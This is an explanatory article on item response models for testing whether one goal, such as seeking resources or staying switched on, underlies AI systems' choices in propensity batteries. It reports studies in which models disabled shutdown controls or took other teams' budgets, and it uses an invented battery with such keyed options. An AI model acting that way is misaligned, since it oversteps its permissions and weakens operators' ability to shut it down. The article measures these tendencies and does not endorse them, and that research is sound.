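# Multidimensional and testlet item response models for testing whether one goal drives an AI system's choices

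## The question, the data and the basic item response model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for tests and questionnaires. Each model gives the probability of a particular answer based on an unobserved trait of the respondent and a few properties of the question. Examiners use these models to score large tests such as the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for many American graduate schools. Researchers now also fit them to the behaviour of AI systems, for example to work out how many separate tendencies are needed to explain the systems' choices.

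A propensity is a system's tendency to act in a certain way when it could act otherwise, whereas its capability is what it can do. In a propensity battery, evaluators give AI systems many choices and record which option each system takes. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released a battery of 8,376 items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. It covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, with ten contexts for each. Every item has three options: one serves the stated objective, one expresses the bias under test, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason.

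Capability can easily leak into a test like this. A system that cannot operate the safe tool reveals nothing about its leanings by avoiding it. *PropensityBench* (2025) deals with this by pairing a safe tool with a harmful one that would complete the task equally well. (Its designers then make the safe tool return errors every time, so in practice the system chooses between persisting with a tool that keeps failing and switching to a harmful one that works.)

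*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. The overall rate doesn't show whether a single goal lies behind these results. The two Gemini models may have a general tendency to gather resources and stay switched on, which appears wherever a task allows it. Alternatively, three of the tasks may happen to include tempting tools, and the two models may cope badly when a procedure stalls.

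The instrumental convergence thesis gives a theoretical reason to take the first story seriously. It holds that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any final goal, so a system with a persistent aim might do both in settings that otherwise have little in common. The practical difference is also large. A developer can train away five separate bad habits one at a time, but if one aim produces all five, removing the budget transfers leaves the aim in place, and the developer should expect it to show up somewhere nobody has tested.

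The method for asking such questions came from human testing. Frederic Lord in the United States, Georg Rasch in Denmark and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed it independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and it spread once personal computers could fit the models. In their post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) begin its history in AI in 2017, when José Hernández-Orallo argued for measuring the abilities of AI systems instead of their scores on particular tasks. By 2025 one group had used item response models to cut six capability benchmarks to under 3% of their 28,632 questions, and another had used a similar model to put about 40 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapted the models from capabilities to propensities, which are tendencies such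 as risk aversion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, in a 2026 paper with the same title as their post, fitted them to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks.

### An invented battery of 20 items

The example here is a battery of 20 items, four in each of five workplace scenarios, which is small enough to reason about by hand. Each item consists of a choice between two options that evaluators give a system, and the system's recorded response. Both options complete the assigned work, but one, called the keyed option, also lets the system keep or gain access or resources. The system scores 1 if it takes the keyed option and 0 otherwise.

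| Scenario | Items | Example of a keyed option |
|---|---|---|
| End of a project | 1–4 | Renew a login that is due to lapse |
| Shared computing budget | 5–8 | Claim credit that another team has not used |
| Server retirement | 9–12 | Postpone the shutdown of the system's own machine |
| Permissions review | 13–16 | Leave its own administrator role off the list for removal |
| Shift handover | 17–20 | Keep a copy of the customer file |

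For example, in item 1 the system has finished a quarterly report, and its login to the finance database expires that night. It can file the report and either let the login lapse or renew it in case someone has questions later. Renewing the login scores 1.

A respondent is whatever supplies one row of data, such as a model, a checkpoint saved partway through training, or one model under one system prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran twelve models under seven system prompts, graded from one extreme of a propensity to the other, and once more with no system prompt. That design would fill 96 rows from only twelve distinct models. The response matrix is the table of scored choices, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. With 100 respondents, the invented battery yields a matrix of 100 rows and 20 columns, or 2,000 zeros and ones.

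Each row's total, though the obvious summary, can hide differences in behaviour that bear on whether a single goal drives the choices. For example, two respondents could both score 8 out of 20, the first by taking the keyed option on all four budget items and all four server items, and the second by taking it on the eight mildest items, spread over all five scenarios.

Item response models use each respondent's whole row of answers to place them on one or more latent dimensions. A latent dimension is an unobserved axis, estimated from the response matrix, along which respondents differ. If every respondent took the keyed option on item 7, that column would be all ones and wouldn't help place anyone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped such columns, along with unanswered items, before fitting, which reduced the number of items from 5,255 to 5,067. A goal that every AI system in the sample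 held with equal strength could therefore be obvious in the raw percentages but missing from the latent dimensions.

### The two-parameter logistic model

The standard model for data of this kind is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. For one respondent and one item, the probability of the keyed option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the latent dimension, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Analysts usually fix the scale so that respondents average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If positions follow a normal curve, a respondent at θ = 1 leans toward the keyed options more strongly than about 84% of respondents do.

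Suppose item 1, the lapsing login, has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. For a respondent at θ = 0, the product a(θ − b) is −0.75, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.75)) = 1 / 3.117, or 0.32. For a respondent at θ = 1, the product is +0.75 and P is 0.68. At θ = 0.5, the two options are equally likely.

Discrimination is how steeply the probability rises with θ. With a = 1.5, a one-unit increase in θ multiplies the odds of the keyed option by exp(1.5), about 4.5. If item 1 had a discrimination of only 0.5, the same two respondents would renew the login with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56, and their answers would do little to tell them apart.

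The probability is less abstract for an AI system than for a person. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring AI systems, notes that nobody can ask a person the same question many times under independent conditions, because people remember. If a model keeps no memory between sessions and its sampling has some randomness, evaluators can give it the same question a hundred times and count how often it renews the login.

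"Difficulty" is an awkward word here because it comes from examinations, where a harder question takes more ability to get right, and in this battery no answer is right. Health researchers have the same problem with symptom checklists. *Severity* is the preferred term in *Psychometric Performance of a Substance Use Symptom Checklist*, where it means the level of the underlying disorder at which a patient has a 50% chance of reporting the symptom. Difficulty in a propensity battery is likewise the level of the latent dimension at which a respondent takes the keyed option half the time. An item whose keyed option disables a shutdown script outright might have b = 2.5. If its discrimination is 1.5, a respondent at θ = 1, who renews the login about two times in three, would disable the script only about one time in ten.

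The scoring determines which end of the scale is high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave a 1 to the response that each benchmark rewards, usually a refusal or a truthful answer, so a high θ in their results means safer behaviour as the benchmark defines it. In the invented battery, a high θ means a stronger lean toward keeping access. Reversing every score would flip the signs of θ and b and leave a unchanged. The choice doesn't affect the substance of the results, but anyone comparing two studies needs to check which direction each one used.

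The raw total loses information under the 2PL because items can differ in discrimination. If all 20 items had the same discrimination (the special case known as the Rasch model), the number of keyed choices would capture all the information about θ in the responses. When discriminations differ, a weighted count is needed to do this, with more discriminating items given more weight. Discriminations do seem to differ in practice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks. The 2PL is still restricted to curves that rise with θ, but some propensity items may need a curve that peaks.

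### Unidimensionality and local independence

Suppose two items both have a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and half the respondents in a pool have θ = 0 while the other half have θ = 1. Across the pool, respondents choose the keyed option on each item 50% of the time. If the two answers were independent across the pool, 25% of respondents would choose both keyed options. The 2PL predicts about 28%, which is the average of about 10% (0.32 × 0.32) for respondents at θ = 0 and about 46% (0.68 × 0.68) for those at θ = 1.

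Within each half, the answers are unrelated. The association in the pool comes entirely from mixing respondents who lean toward access with others who lean that way less. Local independence is the assumption that this holds throughout: responses to different items are unrelated once the latent dimensions are known. For the invented battery with a single dimension, it says that the probability of a whole row is a product,

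P(y₁, y₂, …, y₂₀ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ) × … × P(y₂₀ | θ)

where y₁ is the score on item 1, and so on. A battery is unidimensional, for a given set of respondents, when one latent dimension is enough to make this true. Suppose an analyst already knows a respondent's θ, and then learns that it renewed the login. If the battery is unidimensional, that news should not improve her guess about whether it will claim another team's credit. If the guess does improve, something besides θ links the two answers.

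Real tests rarely meet the condition exactly. *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat*, a study of a medical-school admission test, describes the usual compromise, which is to require a main dimension strong enough that smaller influences don't disturb the estimates. The study lists overlapping content and similar answer formats among these influences, and ignoring them makes a test look more reliable than it is. Four items about the same server retirement are likely to share such an influence.

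Careful item writing does not make a battery unidimensional either. Romero and colleagues designed each item to be sensitive to only one propensity. They then had a second language model, which could not see the intended label, judge the range of propensity levels for which the keyed answer (in their battery, the one that serves the objective) was correct. The judged range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checked the wording, but it could not reveal whether an item written for "need for power" also measures, say, competitiveness. It used no responses from systems taking the test, and the second model rated each item only against the rubric for the propensity it was written for.

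Response data can show that a single dimension is not enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each of their eight safety benchmarks and asked how many factors would explain the correlations among those estimates across 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated (they correlated at 0.01), so a single axis cannot represent both. Eight benchmarks on different subjects are much more varied than 20 items about access and resources, so this result does not predict how many dimensions the invented battery would have.

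### From responses to a goal

Suppose the 20 items pass, and a single θ describes the matrix well. Getting from there to "one goal drives these choices" takes three steps:

1. The responses fit one dimension. A model with a single θ accounts for the response matrix about as well as models with more.
2. The dimension reflects one cause. Some one thing about the systems, the same in all five scenarios, produces the differences along θ.
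3. The cause is a goal, meaning an internal aim that would cause choices across many situations.

Item response models can test only the claim about fit, and the result applies only to the items and respondents tested. Another population of models, or a narrower set of items, may give a different result, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes for failed tests.

The fit cannot support the claim about a single cause because it uses only the zeros and ones. Suppose the systems differ only in how loosely they read company policy, and every keyed option happens to stretch a policy. The matrix would look the same as if the systems differed in how much they sought access, and the 2PL would return the same θ. Two causes that rise and fall together would also look like one. For example, if the newer models in the sample were both looser with rules and keener to finish the job, a single axis running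 from old to new could account for most of the variation in both. The Stanford chapter gives a capability example, a coding benchmark whose answers were already in the models' training data. Scores on it can form an orderly scale that measures memorisation rather than coding ability.

Even if a system's choices have a single cause, that cause might not be a goal. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose to study AI agents as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they have minds. The dispositions they want to measure need only be regularities that appear across controlled conditions. A fixed habit of choosing whichever option mentions continued access would qualify, but a system that has continued access as a goal should also tend to look for another route to it when one is closed.

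Evidence of that kind has to come from changing the situation. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When they permitted the shortcut but made it useless for the task, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower than when it was permitted and useful. The shortcut's usefulness therefore affects how often the model takes it, which counts against a blind habit. A later audit of the transcripts supported 83 shortcut cases. In 74 of them the model had tried the official route first, and in 78 it explained the shortcut by referring to the assigned task. That looks more like determination to finish the task than a lasting desire for resources, though the researchers say that their benchmark measures models' behaviour, not their latent goals.

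## Recording choices and choosing a response curve

Each 0 or 1 in a response matrix depends on somebody's reading of a transcript. Even with a rule as plain as "took the shortcut", the audit of *Instrumental Choices* found three of the original cases unsupported. Changing three cells rarely matters, but decisions such as what counts as a respondent, or what to record when a system declines to choose, change whole rows or columns. Analysts who make these decisions differently can find different numbers of dimensions in the same transcripts.

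It is therefore useful to keep the transcripts with the scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, proposes a record format with separate fields for the original item, the prompt the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. One response can have several scores, so an analyst can recode refusals or change a cut-off and refit the item response model without running any AI system again.

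### What counts as a respondent

A latent dimension describes differences between rows, so its meaning depends on what the rows are.

If the rows are different models, the dimension is an axis along which models differ. This is probably what most people mean by a common goal. But developers often fine-tune the same open models, and the resulting models share quirks. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, plotted the estimated ability of thousands of models on a school politics test against the average probability that each model gave to the correct answers. The points fell along several curved bands, one of which consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral. That family had a pattern of strengths across the items that a single ability score didn't capture. Fifty models derived from the same open model would therefore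 count as far fewer than fifty independent respondents.

If the rows are checkpoints from one training run, the dimension reflects whatever changed during training. Suppose training gradually makes a system more willing to act without asking. Keyed choices may then become more common together in all five workplace scenarios, and the matrix will look unidimensional, with an axis that mostly tracks training time. A developer may want to know this, but it doesn't show that the finished system has an aim that other systems lack.

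Running one model under many prompts is the easiest way to get rows, but the results are also the easiest to misread. Suppose a model chooses the keyed option 20% of the time on a login item and, independently, 20% of the time on a computing-credit item. A persona prompt that tells the model to protect its position raises both rates to 80%. If half the rows use the persona, 34% of rows will show both keyed choices, compared with the 25% expected if answers were independent across all rows. The experimenter's persona prompt created the one dimension in this matrix.

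Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts about as direct as that. To induce strong risk aversion, they told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one had a "massive" advantage, for example more than twice the expected value. For most combinations of model and propensity, the prompted and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher. This is good evidence that prompts can steer the models, but a dimension fitted to those rows would largely recover the levels set in the prompts.

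Even "the model without a persona" is ambiguous, because it can mean the model with no system prompt or with a neutral one. On the same study's risk scale, which runs from −3 (reckless) to +3 (paralysed by caution), Llama 3.2 was estimated at −2.79 with no system prompt and +1.33 with a neutral prompt that asked for no systematic preference. The second estimate fits the responses badly (a pseudo-R² of 0.06), so the true gap may be smaller, but a row labelled "Llama 3.2" still needs its system prompt in the label.

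Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, obtained 630 rows of data from only six models: ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and a liberal and a conservative version of each that they had fine-tuned themselves. They put 105 political statements to the models and ran each model 105 times because they wanted at least five respondents per statement. Since they had trained four of the six models to disagree, their left–right dimension is largely the distance between those fine-tuned versions. They acknowledge that their tool measures bias relative to these baselines.

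Prompted rows are still useful because prompting pushes respondents toward the ends of a scale, where there may be too few unprompted models to show an item's whole curve. But to show that systems themselves differ in some tendency, researchers need to test separately trained models under one fixed prompt. If a single dimension appears only after the persona rows are added, it reflects differences between the personas.

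### Keying the options

The evaluators should fix the scoring key before anyone looks at the responses. Otherwise it is tempting to reverse-score or drop items that don't fit a single dimension, which will make the behaviour look more unidimensional than it is.

A third option makes the score harder to interpret. One of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' risk items offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The $500 scores 1 and the other two score 0. Taking the gamble suggests an appetite for risk, but taking the $400 is a mistake. Because both score 0, a weak model can look biased. An analyst who has kept the raw choices can count how often each respondent picks the dominated option, here the $400, and treat the battery as unable to measure the propensity of a respondent that picks it often.

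With free-form transcripts, evaluators often use a language model as the judge, and it helps to ask it a narrow question. Wachter and colleagues had their judge record only how far each answer agreed with the statement. Whether agreement counted as left or right was already in the key, so a judge with political leanings of its own had less room to apply them. (A judge can still tie items together by misreading all of them in the same way.)

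The 2PL needs responses scored 0 or 1, so an analyst with graded judge scores must choose a cut-off. Suppose a judge rates how strongly each of 100 transcripts expresses the keyed option on item 1, from 1 to 5, and 20 transcripts get a 3, ten get a 4 and ten get a 5. If 3 and above count as keyed, 40% of respondents score 1. If only 4 and 5 count, 20% do. With a discrimination of 1.5 and normally distributed respondents, changing the cut-off moves the item's difficulty from about 0.4 to about 1.3, although the systems' behavior is the same. No cut-off is naturally the right one, so it seems sensible to fix one in advance and report whether a different one changes the number of dimensions. Alternatively, the analyst can keep all five grades and use a model for ordered responses.

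### Refusals to choose

Item 1 allows two answers, but a system may reply that it can't decide about the login without its supervisor. The analyst can score that reply 0, leave the cell blank, or record it as a separate behaviour.

Scoring a refusal as 0 can create a spurious dimension. Suppose half the respondents refuse nine choices in ten and the other half never refuse. Every respondent picks the keyed option in half of the choices it answers, so none leans toward access more than another. After scoring, the first group has a 1 in 5% of its cells and the second in 50%. For any two items, about 13% of respondents will have a 1 on both, compared with about 8% if the items had the same averages but were independent. All 20 items therefore correlate positively. A one-dimensional model will fit well, and the analyst may label the axis "seeking access" when it actually measures willingness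 to answer.

Leaving declined items blank avoids this mistake, but it assumes that the system would have answered them much as it answered the rest. That assumption may be wrong, because a system might decline precisely the items where it leans most strongly toward the keyed option.

Wachter and colleagues took the third course and modelled the two behaviours in turn. The AI models answered in free text, and the judge sorted each answer into four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". The first stage is a 2PL in which a refusal scores 1. The second stage fits a generalised partial credit model to the remaining answers. This model extends the 2PL to ordered categories and allows the step from "disagree" to "agree" to be larger than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Each run gets one position for refusing and another for political leaning.

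The refusal rates differed enormously:

| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% |
| Conservative Llama | 12.56% |
| Liberal Llama | 3.54% |
| Conservative GPT | 1.66% |
| Liberal GPT | 0.42% |

The two ordinary models fell between their liberal and conservative versions in political leaning, and the researchers conclude that off-the-shelf models are less partisan than earlier studies had claimed. The evidence for ChatGPT is thin because it answered only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run, and its refusals determined which ones. A forced multiple-choice format would have produced an answer to every statement, but the researchers cite earlier work in which models gave substantively different answers when forced to choose than when they could reply freely.

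Separating the stages protects the leaning dimension from the artefact above, but fitting them separately doesn't show whether the systems that rarely refuse also lean a particular way. A joint model with two correlated dimensions could estimate that relationship.

### Single responses, repeated samples and probabilities

When a system's choices vary between runs, one run per item measures it imprecisely. With the parameters used earlier for item 1 (a = 1.5, b = 0.5), a respondent at θ = 0 renews the login in about a third of runs, but a single run records only a 0 or a 1. If all 20 items had those parameters, one response to each would estimate this respondent's θ with a standard error of about 0.32. Ten responses to each would reduce the standard error to about 0.10.

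The second figure is right only if the response curve is right. Suppose the respondent renews the login ten times out of ten because something in the wording of item 1 triggers that choice. The model will count one quirk as ten separate signs of a high θ. A single run would never have revealed the quirk, but repeated samples let the analyst compare a respondent's actual rate on an item with the rate that the dimension predicts. If one goal drives all the choices, it should predict most of those rates.

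Asking the same model a question repeatedly doesn't improve estimates of item parameters much. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repetition may reduce the noise in a fixed model's answers, but it doesn't add another independent respondent. In their simulations, the uncertainty about difficulty and discrimination shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents. Halving it therefore takes four times as many distinct models, and often few are available.

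Some models expose a more precise kind of response. If the model must name an option immediately, the evaluator can read off the probability that it gives to each option, and record 0.7 for renewing the login instead of a 1. Takayama and Shimizu fit such fractions and ordinary binary answers with the same 2PL. For each cell, their method adds

y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

to the quantity that the fit maximises, where P is the 2PL probability and y is the recorded response. With y equal to 0 or 1 this is the usual log-likelihood. They let y take any value in between, and repeated samples enter as that many separate terms. For fractions the expression is no longer a true likelihood, but the estimates still aim at the right values as long as the fractions average out to P.

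In simulations with 100 items, probabilities gave the most precise estimates. Adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with binary answers improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with binary answers. Adding binary respondents to a sample with only probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method weights every observation equally, however noisy. The size of the advantage from probabilities depends partly on the noise level the researchers chose for them in the simulation.

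Their real data, results on a large multiple-choice knowledge test called MMLU, show how mixing the two formats can cause problems. For 22 models, the researchers had probabilities from one leaderboard and binary scores from another, and the binary scores tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap closed when the researchers converted the probabilities to binary scores by taking each model's most likely option. Differences in prompts may explain some of the rest.

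The same thing would happen in a propensity battery. If the evaluator always takes the most likely answer, a system with a 0.55 probability of renewing the login will renew it every time, and a system with a 0.45 probability never will. These nearly identical systems then look like opposites, and the item appears to discriminate far better than it does. If some rows hold probabilities and others hold most-likely answers, part of the variation along θ will reflect the format. Many current systems also reason at length before they choose, so they have no single next-word probability to record. Repeated sampling at a fixed setting is more practical for those systems and for any task that involves using tools.

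### Response curves that peak

Under the 2PL, a system with more of the trait is always more likely to choose the keyed option. This is reasonable for an option such as disabling a shutdown script, but less so for a moderate one. A version of item 1 could have three options: let the login lapse, ask the database's owner for another week, or create a permanent credential. A system with little interest in access will let the login lapse, one with some interest will ask, and one with a strong interest will create the credential. If the evaluators score asking as 1, the probability of a 1 rises with θ and then falls.

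Attitude researchers have the same difficulty with moderate statements, which people with views on either side may reject. They addressed it with unfolding, or ideal-point, models. These place items and respondents on the same axis, and agreement becomes less likely the farther a respondent is from the item in either direction. Andrich used one to measure attitudes in 1988, and in 2000 Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin published a general version for items with several ordered answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues draw on both in their model for AI propensities.

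Their version gives each item an "ideal band" instead of a single ideal point. If σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped curve in the 2PL, the probability of the option that scores 1 is

P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Here b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first σ rises as θ passes the lower limit and the second falls as θ passes the upper one, which explains the name "bilogistic". The other two quantities depend on r, half the width of the band:

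a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

These choices make P exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to 0.5 at either limit. For example, a band from 0 to 2 with a = 1 has r = 1, a′ = 2.72 and A = 1.14. A respondent then takes the option with probability 1 at θ = 1, 0.57 at θ = 0 or θ = 2, and 0.07 at θ = −1 or θ = 3. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1, leaving the ordinary 2PL with difficulty b_l.

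Two respondents on opposite sides of that band get the same probability, so failing the item doesn't show whether a system has too much of the propensity or too little. Only items with different bands can distinguish the two cases, and sometimes even those items fail to. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's o1 to the cautious extreme of one scale, the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393. They describe o1 without a prompt as leaning introverted at −0.94, but the standard error was 1.96 and the pseudo-R² was zero, so the data hardly support any lean.

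#### How the researchers annotated the bands

The study covers four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion versus extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. It has about 1,400 items, roughly 350 per propensity.

GPT-4.1 assigned the bands without using the response matrix, by reading each item against a rubric that describes seven levels of bias, from −3 to +3. Its instructions were to identify the unbiased option, then work down from 0, asking at each level whether an agent with that much bias would still choose that option more than half the time. It stopped at the first no, and the last yes became the lower limit. It found the upper limit the same way, working upward. The $500 risk item got a band from −1 to +3, meaning that only a fairly strong taste for risk would make an agent take the gamble.

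This procedure doesn't quite match the formula. At the level of the last yes, the agent should still choose the unbiased option more than half the time, but the formula sets that probability at roughly one half. The real crossing point lies between the last yes and the first no, so the bands are probably a little too narrow.

With the bands fixed, the researchers estimated θ for each model and prompt separately by maximum likelihood. One advantage is that a model's position doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. But the method assumes that the axis exists and that the rubric describes it, so it can't show whether risk aversion in finance and in medicine are one dimension or two, or identify a common goal behind several propensities.

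#### Prediction with and without propensities

The researchers then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model gets right. For each model, they trained random forest classifiers on features of the questions. The baseline used ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, and the extended versions added the annotated propensity levels. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing).

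The first test used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, so that a model prone to overreach (ultracrepidarianism) would fail many. Prompts set this tendency to low, neutral or high. Adding all four propensities to capabilities worked better than using capabilities alone in 20 of the 27 reported combinations of model and prompt, usually by 0.02 or 0.03.

They also tried six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including the LSAT and the SAT. When the classifier had seen other questions from the same benchmarks in training, propensities added 0.0015, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.38). On benchmarks it had not seen, they added 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with an improvement for 10 of 12 models. Using both limits of the band instead of only its midpoint also improved prediction by roughly 0.01.

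These gains are modest, but it makes sense that they appear on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the classifier can't rely on what it has learned about the questions. They are some evidence that the annotations capture something real about the items, but not that a peaked curve fits the responses better than a rising one, because the researchers did not fit a 2PL to the same responses. The researchers also claim in their abstract that the combination beats propensities alone, but they report no classifier trained only on propensities.

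#### The battery of October 2026

The battery by Romero and colleagues extends this work to 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Two of the propensities, with 216 items each, bear directly on resource-seeking. "Need for power" is the tendency to seek personal impact or control, and "power" as a value is the tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. The battery separates them because psychologists do so for humans. The researchers say the distinction has not yet been shown to hold for AI systems. A response matrix with both sets of items would be one way to test this.

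GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels on the scale. For example, if an item separates −3 from −2, its keyed option is right for every level from −2 to +3. Every stored band of levels has this form, with one limit inside the scale and the other at an end, which is −3 for half of the bands and +3 for the rest.

Although the battery builds on the ideal-band model, none of its items was designed to have a response curve that peaks. As θ rises, the keyed option becomes more likely for half of the items and less likely for the other half. Putting the stored limits straight into the formula introduces peaks that the design doesn't contain, because a limit of +3 gives the keyed option a probability of about 0.5 at θ = +3, where it is supposed to be the clear choice. It seems better to treat each item's outer limit as infinite, which turns every item into a 2PL item.

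The number of keyed answers is highest for a respondent near zero and drops toward both ends, so it measures how unbiased a respondent is but not the direction of any bias. An analyst who wants a single axis should reverse the scores on half the items, so that 1 always means the option nearer the positive end. Without this reversal, software that allows only positive discriminations could split the two halves of the items into separate dimensions.

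The label check, in which a second model re-rated every item, also showed that agreement was worst in the middle of the scale. The second model reproduced the stored band exactly for 59.7% of the items labelled −2 to +3, but for only 7.7% of those labelled 0 to +3 and 8.8% of those labelled −3 to 0. Those last two groups matter most for ordinary models, because 47 of the 48 estimates without a system prompt in the earlier four-propensity study lay between −1.4 and +1.4. Romero and colleagues have not yet estimated any system's propensities with the battery, so nobody knows how well the items work with real respondents.

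### How peaked items produce a second dimension

Suppose a battery contains some items whose response curves peak, but an analyst fits rising curves to every item. The respondents form three equal groups, with low, medium and high interest in access. Ten items have keyed options, such as claiming another team's credit, that become more likely as this interest increases. The other ten are like the three-option login item, with asking permission scored as 1.

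| Group | θ | Probability of claiming credit | Probability of asking permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| High | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A single θ determines every probability in the table, and within each group the answers are independent. By construction there is one dimension.

Any two credit items correlate at 0.43 and any two permission items at 0.61, but a credit item and a permission item correlate at exactly zero. This is because both probabilities rise from the low group to the middle one, but one rises and the other falls from the middle group to the high one, and the two changes cancel. A model with one dimension and rising response curves can't reproduce this pattern. If it fits the credit items, it has to give the permission items a discrimination of zero. A model with two dimensions fits much better, so the analyst may well report that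 claiming resources and asking permission are unrelated tendencies, which would be false evidence against a single goal.

The result also depends on who is in the sample. Without the high group, the two kinds of item correlate at 0.35 and one dimension with a rising response curve fits fairly well, because no respondent has passed the peak. A second dimension appears only when the sample includes strongly leaning respondents. An evaluator who starts with ordinary models and later adds a few extreme personas could see the number of dimensions go from one to two and mistakenly conclude that the personas had brought out a new motive.

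A plot of the respondents' scores on the two fitted dimensions can reveal the artefact. In this example, the low group scores low on both, the middle group scores high on permission, and the high group scores high on credit but low on permission again, so the points form an arch. If the two tendencies were separate, the points would scatter more widely, with some respondents high on both. An arch is a good reason to fit an unfolding model and check whether one dimension is enough, provided there are enough respondents on both sides of the peak to estimate it. It doesn't prove that there is a single underlying axis.

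The login item's response curve peaked only because the scoring put the weakest and strongest responses in the same category. If the analyst kept the raw choices, a simpler remedy is to score letting the login lapse as 0, asking as 1 and creating the credential as 2, and then fit a model for ordered responses like the one Wachter and colleagues used.

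## How item difficulty and discrimination change the apparent number of goals

Response curves that keep rising can also produce a false second dimension if some keyed options are much more popular than others and the analyst summarises the items by their ordinary correlations.

Suppose each of the five workplace scenarios has two mild items and two severe ones. On a mild item, such as renewing a login, 90% of respondents take the keyed option. On a severe one, such as disabling a shutdown script, 10% do. Suppose also that a single trait, the pull toward keeping access, fixes every answer exactly. The tenth of respondents with the strongest pull take all 20 keyed options, the tenth with the weakest pull take none, and everyone else takes the ten mild ones only. With 100 respondents, any pairing of a mild item with a severe one gives these counts:

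| | Mild item: 0 | Mild item: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe item: 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Severe item: 1 | 0 | 10 |

The ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones has its own name, the phi coefficient. If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, the formula, as given by Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here that is 100/900, or 0.11. Any two mild items have identical columns and correlate at 1, as do any two severe items.

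Analysts often count dimensions using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction through the data, and for 20 items they sum to 20. In this matrix the largest is 10 × (1 + 1/9), about 11.1, the next is 10 × (1 − 1/9), about 8.9, and the other 18 are zero. An analyst who follows the common rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1 would report two dimensions. After she rotates the axes to line up with groups of items, one dimension will contain the mild items and the other the severe ones. She might call them "keeping routine access" and "resisting shutdown" and conclude that the systems have two separate goals, although one trait produced every answer.

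### The ceiling on a correlation

The 0.11 is low because it can't be any higher. Suppose a share p of respondents take the keyed option on one item and a larger share q take it on another. The share taking both can't exceed p, so the covariance can't exceed p − pq, or p(1 − q). Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives

φ_max = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

This equals 1 only when p = q. For 10% and 90% it is 1/9, and for 40% and 60% it is 0.67.

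Real batteries are noisier than this, but the problem remains. Suppose the items follow the 2PL with a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties of about −1.9 and +1.9, which again gives keyed rates of 90% and 10%. Items then correlate at about 0.21 within a group and 0.10 between groups. The two largest eigenvalues are 3.8 and 1.9, so the same rule still gives two dimensions. If the difficulties are closer together, so that the keyed rates are 60% and 40%, all the correlations are close to 0.28 and only one eigenvalue exceeds 1.

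Dividing each correlation by its ceiling fixes the noiseless example, where every value becomes 1, but overcorrects badly in the noisy one. There, the correlation between a mild and a severe item rises to 0.87 while the correlations within each group stay at 0.21. The matrix also acquires an eigenvalue of −5.9, which is impossible for a true correlation matrix because its eigenvalues are variances. Warrens (2008), in *On Association Coefficients for 2×2 Tables*, showed that the same division turns phi and a family of related coefficients into Loevinger's H.

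### Difficulty factors

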